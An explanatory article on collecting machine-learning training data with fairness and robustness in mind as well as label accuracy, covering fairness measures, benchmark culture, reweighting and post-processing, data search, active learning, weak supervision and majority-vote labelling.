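# Collecting training data for fairness and robustness as well as label accuracy

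## What it means to collect data for accuracy, fairness and robustness

Data collection in machine learning means acquiring, labelling and improving the examples from which a computer program learns a task. The resulting program, called a model, reflects the strengths and gaps of those examples. For instance, a model trained only on daylight photographs may do poorly at night, however good the learning method. Most data collection methods aim to maximize the model's average accuracy. Some researchers argue that collectors should also consider whom the model is accurate for and whether it will stay accurate when circumstances change.

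### Training and testing a model

The usual setting is supervised learning, in which each training example pairs an input with a label, the recorded answer. For a lender, the input might be an applicant's income and credit history, and the label might be whether the applicant repaid. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, uses the example of a detector, where the inputs are energy readings from many sensors and the label is whether an electron or a proton produced them.

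A model is a mathematical function with adjustable internal numbers, its parameters. A loss function L scores each prediction f(x) by how far it falls from the label y. Training takes the average loss over all n examples,

(1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ))],

and shifts the parameters, step by step, in whatever direction lowers that average. Each example has the same weight in the sum, so a group with a tenth of the examples has a tenth of the influence.

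A flexible model can fit its training examples closely and still fail on new ones, so a low average training error proves little by itself. Developers hold back a test set from training and use the model's error on it to estimate its error on unseen cases. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split into training and test sets the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. Duarte and colleagues warn against using the test set to make any decision about the model; a separate validation set serves that purpose.

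The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that generalization concerns new examples from the same distribution, meaning the same underlying mix of cases. A test set split off from the same data as the training set has the same gaps, so a good score on it doesn't reveal them.

### Acquiring, labelling and improving

*A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Roh, Heo and Whang, 2018) divides data collection into acquisition, labelling and improvement. Its example is a factory that wants a model to spot scratches and dents on gears. If the factory has no images, it can acquire them by installing cameras, then label them by paying online crowd workers to mark each one as normal or defective. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) keeps the same division and gives re-labelling as an example of improvement, in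 which several people label the same image and the majority answer replaces the old label.

*Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) uses "data acquisition" only for obtaining the right amounts of new data, as opposed to labelling data one already has. The distinction matters because labelling cannot supply missing data, such as pictures from a production line that has no camera.

### What label accuracy leaves out

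Label accuracy is the share of training examples whose recorded answer is correct, and it is often well below 100%. Whang and colleagues cite reports that 8 to 38% of labels are wrong in several real-world datasets, and describe one collection of animal photographs in which annotators mistook cheetahs for jaguars and other animals. Large neural networks can memorise such mistakes, so there is good reason to get the labels right.

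Even if every label in a dataset is correct, the dataset may contain few cases of some kinds, and a model trained on it may do poorly on those cases. Suppose all the labels are correct, and of every 1,000 people the model makes predictions about, 900 belong to group A and 100 to group B.

| Group | People | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 4% | 36 |
| B | 100 | 24% | 24 |
| Both | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |

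The overall error rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 24% = 6%. A developer who looks only at this total sees a model that is right 94% of the time and misses that it is wrong for nearly a quarter of group B. That group makes up a tenth of the people but accounts for two-fifths of the errors. The disparity is visible in the error gap (the difference between the groups' error rates), which is 20 percentage points, and in the worst-group error (the highest error rate of any group), which is 24%.

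Aiming to lower the average error also steers effort away from group B. Cutting group A's error by one point lowers the average by 0.9 points, while the same cut for group B lowers it by 0.1. Group B's error would have to fall nine points, from 24% to 15%, to lower the average as much as a one-point cut for group A.

Group B may fare so badly despite its perfect labels because the dataset has too few examples of it. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a medical dataset for adults aged 18 to 60, of whom perhaps 5% are pregnant. Even a perfect random sample would reproduce that small share, leaving the model few pregnant patients to learn from. Alternatively, group B's outcomes may be harder to predict from the recorded information, in which case more examples of the same kind may help little. The error rates alone are not enough to tell which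 cause applies.

Average accuracy can hide errors on rare outcomes as well as on small groups. The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* gives the example of a model that always predicts that a person will not die in a traffic accident next year. The model would be right about almost everyone but useless for judging risk.

### Three measures of fairness

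Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness, and three recur in work on data collection. In the formulas below, Y is the true answer, Ŷ is the model's prediction and Z is the person's group. For a lender, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 means the model recommends approval. P(A | B) is the probability of A among people for whom B is true.

Equal error rates require the model to be wrong equally often in each group:

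P(Ŷ ≠ Y | Z = A) = P(Ŷ ≠ Y | Z = B).

The model in the table misses this by 20 points. Tae and Whang favour the measure for any product that should give different customers similar service. They apply it to all kinds of groups, including sales regions as well as groups defined by race or gender.

Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable predictions in each group, whatever the true answers:

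P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, objected that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. They added that this can happen without any ill will when there is little or no training data for the second group. A model can therefore satisfy demographic parity even when its error rates differ greatly between groups.

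Their own proposal was equalized odds, which compares like with like. Among people who would repay, both groups should have the same chance of approval, and the same should hold among people who would default:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = A, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = B, Y = y), for y = 1 and for y = 0.

A perfectly accurate model always satisfies equalized odds, though it may well fail demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues saw this as a practical advantage because a decision maker held to equalized odds has a reason to collect data that allow better predictions for every group.

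These measures can conflict. Suppose that half of group A would repay a loan, but only a fifth of group B would. A model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. It then approves 55% of group A and 34% of group B, which violates demographic parity. Its error rate is 15% for group A and 18% for group B, which also violates equal error rates.

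The clash between equalized odds and demographic parity does not depend on the numbers chosen. Under equalized odds, the difference in approval rates equals

(approval rate among repayers − approval rate among defaulters) × (difference in repayment rates).

When the groups repay at different rates, this product is zero only if the model approves repayers and defaulters equally often, which would make it useless to a lender.

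Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that estimate a probability. One condition they studied, calibration, means for example that about 30% of the people in each group who receive a score of 30% turn out positive. They also required that people with the same true outcome receive the same average score in both groups. These conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups (equal base rates). Even approximately meeting them all requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) showed that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify a model as fair, although approximate fairness remains possible, with larger sacrifices as base rates diverge.

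A collector who wants fairness must first choose how to measure it. The error gap and worst-group error are the most natural choices, because new examples can lower a model's errors but cannot change how many people in each group repay.

### Three kinds of robustness

Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change, when data are noisy, or when someone tampers with them.

A change of conditions is called a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The physicists in Duarte and colleagues' work always face one because they train on simulated particle collisions, and the simulation never matches the real detector perfectly. In the invented case above, a mild shift would be a rise in group B's share of users from 10% to 50%. The overall error would climb from 6% to 14%, although the error rate within each group would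 stay the same. A new detector or a new type of case can do more damage by raising the error rates themselves, especially if the model relied on a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general.

Noise is accidental corruption of data, such as wrong labels, blurred images and missing sensor readings. Label accuracy measures only the first of these.

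Data poisoning is deliberate tampering, in which an attacker plants or alters training examples to make the model fail. Whang and colleagues point out that the web has made this easy, since anyone can publish a dataset that search engines may list, and a developer may then harvest it without knowing that it is poisoned.

A robust model is not necessarily fair. According to Whang and colleagues, methods for training robust models mostly aim to improve overall accuracy, with little regard for differences between groups.

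### The claim and the four views

In the closing section of their survey, Whang and colleagues list five directions in which they expect research to converge, one of which is widening the aims of data collection. Most of the machine-learning literature, they write, assumes that the input data is already given. Researchers in data management, the field concerned with storing, finding and cleaning data, do study collection, but to make models accurate. Whang and colleagues believe this work will expand to a point where data collection "needs to also consider fairness and robustness".

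The wording is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, and the survey includes no experiment that tests it. The survey describes a few systems that already take groups into account when acquiring data. Whang helped build one of them, Slice Tuner, so the recommendation comes partly from people with a method to offer.

Other work supports both observations. Whang and colleagues report a common complaint from industry that research institutions put 90% of their machine-learning effort into algorithms and 10% into preparing data, although the time each takes in practice suggests the split should be reversed. Shahbazi and colleagues add that data scientists usually have no control over collection and work with "found data", so they have to take the dataset as given. As recently as June 2026, Hedman, Alger and colleagues wrote in *FairBED* that Bayesian experimental design, a statistical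 method for choosing which observations to make, had traditionally sought only the most informative data. They also noted that most work on fairness concerns models rather than the datasets behind them.

The meaning of "consider fairness" is less settled. Hedman and colleagues call data fair if a model trained on them would learn no link between the quantity of interest and a sensitive attribute, for instance between insurance risk and skin colour. A collector with that goal might choose different observations from one who wants to reduce group B's 24% error rate.

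Researchers hold four views on what to do. Some take the dataset as fixed and improve the model or its training, which lets them compare methods on equal terms. Those who collect for accuracy hold that more examples and better labels are the surest way to improve a model, for small groups as well as large ones. Whang and colleagues are among those who would collect data with groups and changing conditions in mind, deciding in advance whose cases and which circumstances the data must include. Others doubt that collecting data is the remedy, because the problem may be what the model is trained to predict. Barocas and colleagues write that where people cannot agree on an adequate target, it may be right to suspend the use of supervised learning.

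## The case for taking the data as given

Most machine-learning researchers start with a dataset that someone else gathered and look for the method that learns the most from it. This approach has a basis in theory and has worked well for comparing methods. Researchers who follow it can still try to make a model fairer by changing how they train it or how they turn its predictions into decisions.

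### How the data came to be fixed

Textbook theory treats the n training examples as independent random draws from a distribution D, the mix of cases on which the model will be used. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the function f with the lowest average loss on those examples. If the assumption about the draws holds, and n is large enough relative to the flexibility of the functions being considered, a low average loss on the sample is good evidence of a low average loss on new cases from D.

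In this account, the distribution D determines the mix of people and circumstances in the data, so a collector can only increase the sample size n. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) describes a training set by its allocation α, the share of examples from each group, and lets the learner choose α as well as the model f. In these terms, taking the data as given means holding α constant.

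Shared datasets became common for more practical reasons. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt tested the perceptron, an early neural network, on the letters E and X and many altered copies of them. Researchers who make up their own inputs can pick ones that suit their method. By the mid-1980s many funders had grown wary of AI research because researchers so often promised too much. The chapter *Datasets* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook describes how Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, responded with shared speech datasets and regular tests. One of these datasets, TIMIT, contains 6,300 utterances from 630 speakers and has a fixed split into training and test sets.

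In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put online a collection of datasets that grew into the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Researchers adopted it quickly because they could compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks. Public contests later allowed the same kind of comparison. In 2006 the film-rental company Netflix released about 100 million film ratings and offered $1 million for better predictions. The contest drew 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. Matrix factorisation, which researchers had proposed for film recommendations as early as 1998, proved effective on the Netflix leaderboard.

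These shared datasets, with fixed tests and scores, are known as benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) borrows a phrase from Hardt to call them the "iron rule" of machine learning, because researchers justify a new algorithm largely by beating the best previous score.

### Why comparisons need a shared dataset

Researchers could instead publish a sampling procedure and let each laboratory collect its own data, as many other sciences do, but their results would then be harder to compare. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures closely. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet, apparently because the new pictures were slightly harder. According to *Datasets*, the drop was equal to about five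 years of progress in image classification. A difference of that size between two laboratories' pictures could easily hide which laboratory had the better method.

The ranking of the models changed far less than their scores. Those that did better on the old test sets generally did better on the new ones too. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but as different from it as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

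These results are the best argument for treating the dataset as fixed. Even if a dataset is unrepresentative and the accuracy measured on it may not hold elsewhere, it can still show which of two methods is better. A hospital or a lender can then train the better method on its own records. For this reason, Hardt treats rankings, rather than scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks. Constantly refreshing the data also has drawbacks. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, proves that progress can stall after a few rounds when developers alternate between fitting a model and collecting examples that defeat it.

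However, the evidence for stable rankings is mostly about average accuracy, and the model with the best average may not have the lowest worst-group error. Rankings also don't always carry over to other datasets. Support vector machines matched neural networks on the handwritten-digit benchmarks of the 1990s, which helped turn researchers away from neural networks until these did much better on ImageNet.

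Everyone who uses a shared dataset also inherits its gaps. About 70% of the speakers in TIMIT are men and 92% are white, and many worked for Texas Instruments, so it is not surprising that early speech recognisers worked less well for some groups than others. Even fairness researchers' favourite dataset, Adult, is odd. It comes from the 1994 US census and is used to predict who earns more than $50,000. In most applications, models do worse on disadvantaged groups, but a standard model on Adult is about 85% accurate overall, 91% accurate for Black people and nearly 93% accurate for women, because almost everyone recorded in those groups earned less than the cut-off.

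Hardt adds that the arrangement has weakened now that language models train on huge, barely curated collections of web pages. Nobody can hold the training data constant across such models, and a worse model may score higher because its data happened to include more material like the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on task-specific data before comparing them, so that they share a dataset for the last step of training.

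### Found data and the rewards for model work

Many analysts work with found data, which often come from people who took part for reasons quite different from the analyst's. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes a diabetes dataset from research on the Akimel O'odham, a Native American people whom officials and researchers called the Pima. Machine-learning researchers have used the dataset thousands of times as a practice exercise, but none of them can go back and record another measurement.

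Privacy concerns can also prevent data collection. After two researchers identified some subscribers behind Netflix's supposedly anonymous ratings, the company faced lawsuits and cancelled its plans for a second contest.

Dataset reuse has become heavily concentrated. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied 26,691 papers across 133 machine-learning tasks. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when researchers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 when they all use the same one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60, and they estimated a rise of 0.113 since 2015 after allowing for the size and age of each task. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Koch and colleagues thought some of this concentration was justified, because a benchmark needs many users before its scores mean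 much, and large institutions that pay for a dataset spare smaller ones the cost. But they warned that researchers were relying on datasets made for other purposes. In more than half of the tasks, at least 57.8% of dataset use involved a dataset borrowed from another task.

Later papers report similar findings. *DataFinder* (2023) found that, in every field it examined, more than half of the papers that used public data used at least one of the five most popular datasets. *AgentExpt* (2025) drew on 108,825 papers and reported strong reuse of both datasets and baselines, the existing methods that researchers compare new ones against. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (September 2026) found that a few benchmarks dominate research on recommendation software, while many other datasets appear only rarely.

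People who build AI gain more in their careers from working on models than from working on data. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 people in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who were building AI for high-stakes uses such as cancer detection and landslide warnings. Papers about models brought citations and jobs, while careful data work was hard to track and rarely rewarded. University courses used small, clean practice datasets and taught little about collecting or labelling data.

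Of those practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", a chain of harmful effects that begins with a data problem and often surfaces only after the model is in use, and 45.3% had experienced two or more. One team predicted where poachers would strike and did not learn that its data left out most of the attacks until patrollers disputed the predictions. A clean-energy team trained its model on satellite images of the north-eastern United States and could not use it in the intended region, where the terrain, clouds and pollution were different. The percentages come from self-reports by a small group that the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, so they do not measure how common such failures are across the industry.

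The fixed-dataset assumption describes some applied work poorly. About 74% of the practitioners in the same interviews had collected data from scratch, often without training in how to do it.

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267, asking more directly about fairness. Of those surveyed, 65% said their teams had some control over data collection and curation, and 58% of that group, or about 38% of all respondents, said they considered fairness at that stage. Among the 21% whose teams had already tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% had tried collecting more training data, the most common approach.

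Teams that wanted better data did not always know how to get it. Most interviewees said their teams had no process for collecting balanced or representative datasets. An engineer working on automated essay scoring needed more high-scoring essays by African American students, but could not tell which schools to approach without first paying to score all the essays. Holstein and colleagues recruited participants through contacts and online communities and may have reached people with an unusual interest in fairness, so the true shares could well be lower.

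Holstein and colleagues observed that academic fairness researchers overwhelmingly developed algorithms for a fixed dataset, while practitioners tended to look to the training data first. Several years later, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) reviewed the literature in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* and found that most of the effort was still at the modelling stage.

### Fairness without new data

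That effort has produced three widely used techniques for making a model fairer without collecting anything.

**Importance weighting** corrects for a training set whose mix differs from the population's. If group g makes up a share γ of the population and a share α of the training set, each of its examples receives the weight

w = γ / α.

Training then minimises the average of w × L(f(x), y) over all the examples. Suppose a lender has 900 training examples from group A and 100 from group B, but expects equal numbers of applicants from each. Group A's weight is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and group B's is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. With these weights, each group counts as 500 examples.

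The weights correct the mix but add no information about group B. With error rates of 4% for A and 24% for B, chance alone would typically shift an estimate of the average error by about 0.7 percentage points without the weights and 2.2 points with them, because half of the weighted estimate rests on 100 people. With 500 examples from each group, the typical shift would be about 1.1 points. Rolf and colleagues warn more generally that very large weights make the estimate erratic. Importance weighting also does nothing for a group that is small in both the population and the training set, because if B makes up a tenth of each, every weight is 1.

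**Group distributionally robust optimisation** ignores population shares and minimises the loss of whichever group fares worst:

minimise over f: the largest, across groups g, of (1/n_g) × (total loss on group g's examples),

where n_g is the number of training examples from group g. A common way to do this is to raise the weight of the group with the highest current loss, adjust the model, and repeat. The three possible models below show how the choice of objective matters.

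| Model | Error, group A | Error, group B | Average, 90% A and 10% B | Average, half A and half B | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 24% | 6% | 14% | 24% |
| 2 | 8% | 14% | 8.6% | 11% | 14% |
| 3 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |

A developer who minimises the ordinary average on the 900 and 100 examples picks model 1. One who uses importance weighting for an even split picks model 2, and one who uses group distributionally robust optimisation picks model 3. But among 900 people from A and 100 from B, moving from model 2 to model 3 prevents one mistake in B and causes 45 more in A. In experiments, Rolf and colleagues found that both techniques could help under-represented groups, though less than a better mix of training data would.

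**Post-processing** leaves the trained model alone and changes how its scores become decisions. In its simplest form, each group has its own cut-off:

approve a person in group g if the score is at least t_g.

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score 60 or more. Among applicants who would repay, 80% of those in group A reach that score, but only 60% of those in group B do. If 80% of B's repayers score at least 52, lowering B's cut-off to 52 gives repayers in both groups the same chance of approval.

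Equalized odds also requires equal approval rates among people who would default, and separate cut-offs may not achieve both. Hardt, Price and Srebro's solution allows some random decisions. Suppose a model approves 90% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group A, but 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group B. The lender could ignore the model for a random two-sevenths of group A and approve a fifth of those people by lot. Group A's rates would then match B's. The lender would satisfy equalized odds by approving fewer of A's repayers, without helping anyone in B.

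All three techniques cost little compared with a new round of collection, and other researchers with the same dataset can repeat them and check the results. They also spare people from giving more personal information, provided the developer already knows who belongs to which group. Importance weighting and group distributionally robust optimisation require group membership for the training examples, and group-specific cut-offs require it for every new applicant. Many of the teams in Holstein and colleagues' study had this information only for whole schools or regions, if at all. Companies that serve American schoolchildren, for instance, are usually not allowed to collect it about individual pupils.

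The law can make the information hard to use even when it exists. Black and colleagues describe an investigation of the US lender Upstart, which began in 2020 after the civil rights organisation NAACP raised concerns about racial discrimination. The investigators ruled out the usual fairness algorithms, apparently because using race to change a model's behaviour carried legal risks. They instead tried different combinations of the applicant information that Upstart already held, and found a model that was less discriminatory but somewhat less accurate. By the time they finished, Upstart had updated its own model.

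### Holding the model still and changing the data

Since about 2021, more researchers have treated the dataset as something to improve. *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes a movement to improve the quality and quantity of data while keeping the model relatively fixed. The computer scientist Andrew Ng helped popularise it with a competition in which entrants could change only the dataset. Zha and colleagues see this as complementing work on models, since better models can help generate or clean data.

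NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, also began to reward dataset work in 2021, when it introduced a track for papers on datasets and benchmarks. Koch and colleagues welcomed the track but doubted it would be enough to broaden the range of data in use, because a few wealthy institutions produce most of the popular datasets. They also called for substantial funding for dataset builders elsewhere.

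*DataComp* (2023), which appeared in that track, reversed the usual benchmark by fixing the model and varying the data. Entrants filtered a collection of 12.8 billion pairs of images and text from the web or brought in other sources. They all used the same code to train CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with descriptions, so differences in their scores on 38 test sets reflected differences in the data.

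A contest at NeurIPS 2025 applied the idea to models that answer questions about images. Under the plan for *DCVLR*, each entrant would prepare 1,000 or 10,000 training examples, and the organisers would fine-tune the same model, Molmo, on each set. On the DCVLR (2025) leaderboard, the winning dataset led to 46.1% accuracy, against 38.8% for the organisers' baseline. The choice of data clearly mattered, but four of the eight teams finished below the baseline, one of them at 20.5%.

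*DataMaster* (2026) used AI agents to search for outside data and prepare it, while keeping the training code fixed. The tasks included machine-learning competitions and the later stages of training language models.

Most of this work still aims at overall performance. Shin (2026), from the team that won the 2025 contest, found that choosing examples of suitable difficulty helped most. Larger datasets mainly made the results steadier from one run to the next, and common rules for making the data more diverse did not help and often did harm. These findings concern average accuracy on the contest's questions, which could stay almost unchanged even if a rule helped a small group.

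## The case for collecting for accuracy: more examples and better labels

Researchers in data management treat a dataset as something a developer can extend and repair, usually to make a model more accurate. Their methods all take money or time, so a collector also has to decide what to spend it on next and when to stop.

### Finding and making examples

The data a developer needs may already exist elsewhere in the same company without anyone on the team knowing. *Goods* (Halevy, Olston, Whang and colleagues, 2016) describes a catalogue that Google built to help its staff find such data. The software scans the company's storage systems and records each dataset's size, its columns, and which programs created and read it, with no extra work for the owners. It covered tens of billions of datasets, although Roh and colleagues note that people could search it only by keyword. Google Dataset Search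 does a similar job for the public web but relies on publishers to describe their own data.

Keywords are not much use to someone who has a table and wants to find related ones. *Finding Related Tables* (Das Sarma, Fang and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes two ways of extending a table. A lender with records of 1,000 applicants could add the rows of a second table with the same columns, which gives more examples (a union). Or it could match each applicant's postcode to a table of local unemployment rates, which gives more information about each existing example (a join).

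*Finding Related Tables in Data Lakes for Interactive Data Science* (Zhang and Ives, 2020) presents Juneau, a tool that searches for extra training data and joinable tables from inside the notebook where a data scientist writes and runs code. It compares the tables' contents and how people produced them. In a later case study, *Searching Data Lakes for Nested and Joined Data*, Zhang, Chen and Ives (2024) improved classification accuracy by up to 19.5% with data found this way. However, Roh and colleagues describe experiments in which developers could often skip a join without losing accuracy, since a model that already has the postcode, for example, may not need the unemployment rate as well.

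A search can turn up dozens of candidate datasets, and training a model on every one to see which help is expensive. Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Dataset Selection for High-Quality Data Sharing*, proposed a method called DaSH that needs fewer trials because it uses the fact that datasets come in collections, such as all those from one hospital. DaSH keeps an estimate of how useful each collection is, and each dataset within it, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. At every step it draws a random value from each collection's range of plausible values, takes the collection with the highest draw, and then picks a dataset inside it the same way. Poorly known collections sometimes draw high values, so they get a chance too. After trying the dataset, DaSH updates both estimates. In the simplest case, where datasets in a collection differ from one another about as much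 as repeated trials of one dataset do, the dataset's estimate after n trials is

(collection's estimate + n × dataset's average result) / (n + 1).

An untried dataset therefore starts with the reputation of its collection, and its own results gradually take over.

Zhou and colleagues tested DaSH on pictures of digits from five sources, with three datasets from each. Models trained only on their own data averaged 51.2% accuracy. Adding the datasets that DaSH chose raised this to 78.3%, close to the 78.8% reached by using all the data from the matching source. The best of four methods that select individual examples reached 60.8%. Choosing well depended largely on leaving data out, because digits from the wrong source generally made a model worse. Zhou and colleagues mention fairness only as something a future version might consider.

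If no suitable data exist, a collector can make some. Data augmentation alters existing examples, for instance by rotating or distorting photographs. Whang and colleagues describe AutoAugment, which tries different distortions, trains a model on the results and keeps the distortions that raise accuracy on a validation set. Mixup blends two examples from different classes and blends their labels to match. Generative adversarial networks pair a program that produces fake examples with one that tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. A simulator can produce examples completely different from existing data, which these networks cannot, but it is limited by what its designers built into it. Developers of driving software use simulators to produce crashes that would be dangerous to stage. A collector can also pay crowd workers to find or create examples.

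### Getting labels for less

Labeling examples by hand is usually the most accurate method, but it is slow. ImageNet's tens of millions of pictures took years to label. Two families of methods get more use out of a small number of hand-made labels.

Semi-supervised learning uses existing labels to infer the missing ones. In self-training, the simplest form, a developer trains a model on the labelled examples, applies it to the unlabelled ones, adds its most confident predictions to the training set as if they were true labels, and repeats. This works only if the model's confidence is reliable, since a confident mistake becomes training data for the next round. Tri-training reduces this risk by using three models and giving each one a new label only when the other two agree on it.

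Active learning does nearly the opposite and has people label the examples that are hardest for the model. Suppose a model for inspecting gears gives three unlabelled photographs a 97%, 52% and 10% chance of showing a defect. Self-training would label the first as defective. Uncertainty sampling, the simplest kind of active learning, would send the second to a human inspector, because its probability is closest to 50%. The two methods combine well because they label different examples. When there are more than two possible answers, margin sampling picks the example with the smallest difference between the model's two most probable answers. Query-by-committee trains several models and picks the examples on which they disagree most.

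A model can also be uncertain about an example because it is an outlier, such as a photograph of the factory floor, so some methods favor uncertain examples that resemble many others. Roh and colleagues warn anyone who hopes to reuse the data that examples selected using one model may not suit another.

Labels may also differ in price. *How to Purchase Labels?* (2025) treats labelling as a market and studies a rule that ranks the available labels by estimated usefulness divided by price. The estimates need constant updating because a label's value depends on which others the buyer already has. For example, a second photograph of the same scratch is worth less than the first.

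### Labelling by rules that disagree

Weak supervision uses rules to label many examples at once, which is faster than labelling them individually but makes more mistakes. The best-known system is Snorkel (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017). A user writes short programs, called labelling functions, each of which either labels an example or abstains. Snorkel estimates how accurate each function is, combines their outputs into a probability for each possible label, and trains a model on those probabilities.

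Take an invented shop that wants to sort product reviews into positive and negative. It has three rules:

- The star rating decides. This rule is right 90% of the time.
- The review is positive if it contains more approving words than disapproving ones. This is right 60% of the time.
- The review is positive if it is short, because unhappy customers tend to write more. This is also right 60% of the time.

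A one-star review reads "Not good, not great, not worth it." The first rule labels it negative. The other two label it positive, so a plain majority vote gets it wrong. If the rules make their mistakes independently, and positive and negative reviews are equally common, the evidence is better expressed as odds. The first rule gives odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 to 1 that the review is negative. Each of the others gives odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 to 1 that it is positive. Together the odds are

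9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1 that the review is negative,

or a probability of 80%. In training, the final model then counts this review as 80% negative and 20% positive, so a doubtful label has less influence than a certain one.

The shop does not know these accuracies in advance, and Snorkel works them out without any correct answers, from how often the rules agree. With three independent rules the calculation is short. Write c for 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For any two rules,

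2 × (rate of agreement) − 1 = c₁ × c₂.

In the example, the first rule, the star rating, agrees with each of the others on 58% of reviews, and the other two agree with each other on 52%. The products are therefore 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives c² = 0.64 for the star rating, so if the rules do better than guessing, c is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. Snorkel fits a more general statistical model, but it also estimates accuracy from how often the rules agree.

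A method that assumes labelling functions are independent can go badly wrong when they are not. Ratner and colleagues give an example with ten functions, of which five always output the same coin flip and five are independent and 99% accurate. The method would rate the five matching functions as perfect and the accurate ones as no better than chance. Snorkel therefore also looks for functions that agree suspiciously often.

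In 2017, models trained on Snorkel's labels came within an average of 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labelled datasets. In one test, rules applied to radiologists' written reports labelled the matching chest X-rays, and the resulting model could then classify X-rays without reports. Ratner and colleagues also took a day to teach a group of biomedical researchers to use the system. Of the 14 researchers whose work they scored, eight built models that matched or beat those trained on the labels crowd workers could have produced by hand in seven hours. Rules are easier to write for some tasks than others, though. A keyword search takes one line of code, but a rule for recognising a bicycle in a photograph is close to impossible to write.

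### Repairing labels

Instead of collecting new labels, a developer can check the old ones. The simplest check is to ask several people and take the majority answer. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out what this buys. If three labellers are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

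p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If three labellers are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, their majority vote is right with probability 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. Among 1,000 examples, the expected number of wrong labels falls from 200 with one labeller to 104 with three. The benefit depends heavily on how accurate the individual labellers are.

| One labeller is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
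|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

Taking a majority vote helps less when labellers differ in skill. If three labellers are right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 90.2% of the time, hardly better than the best labeller alone. If they are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, the majority is right only 91% of the time, so the developer should use the best labeller alone.

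Independence matters here too, especially now that developers often use large language models to label data. Three answers from one model are likely to be less independent than answers from three people. If the model is right on 80% of examples and makes the same mistakes every time, the majority answer is still right only 80% of the time. Different models may also share mistakes if they learned from similar text. A language model fits more naturally into a scheme like Snorkel's, as one of several labelling functions whose accuracy the developer has to estimate. A few hundred examples labelled by people would let the developer check the model's accuracy directly.

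Two thousand extra labels could give 1,000 existing examples two more labels each, or label 2,000 new examples. To compare these options, Sheng and colleagues took 12 datasets, replaced some of the true labels with random errors, trained decision trees on them and tested the trees against the true answers. On a dataset describing mushrooms, a tree trained with perfect labels soon classified every mushroom correctly, but no amount of data helped when the labels were right only half the time. Between these extremes, worse labels meant lower accuracy for the same number of examples.

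Whang and colleagues summarise this result by saying that when labels are poor, accuracy eventually stops rising no matter how much data is added, and only better labels can raise it further. Sheng and colleagues are more cautious. They found that more examples still helped at any fixed label quality above a coin flip, but how much each one helped depended on that quality and on the number of examples already collected. With 100 mushrooms and labels that were 60% right, relabelling the same mushrooms worked better than labelling new ones, even when new mushrooms were free. With 50 mushrooms and labels that were 80% right, labelling new mushrooms worked better, because a few more rounds of labelling made the original 50 labels almost perfect and further relabelling could add little.

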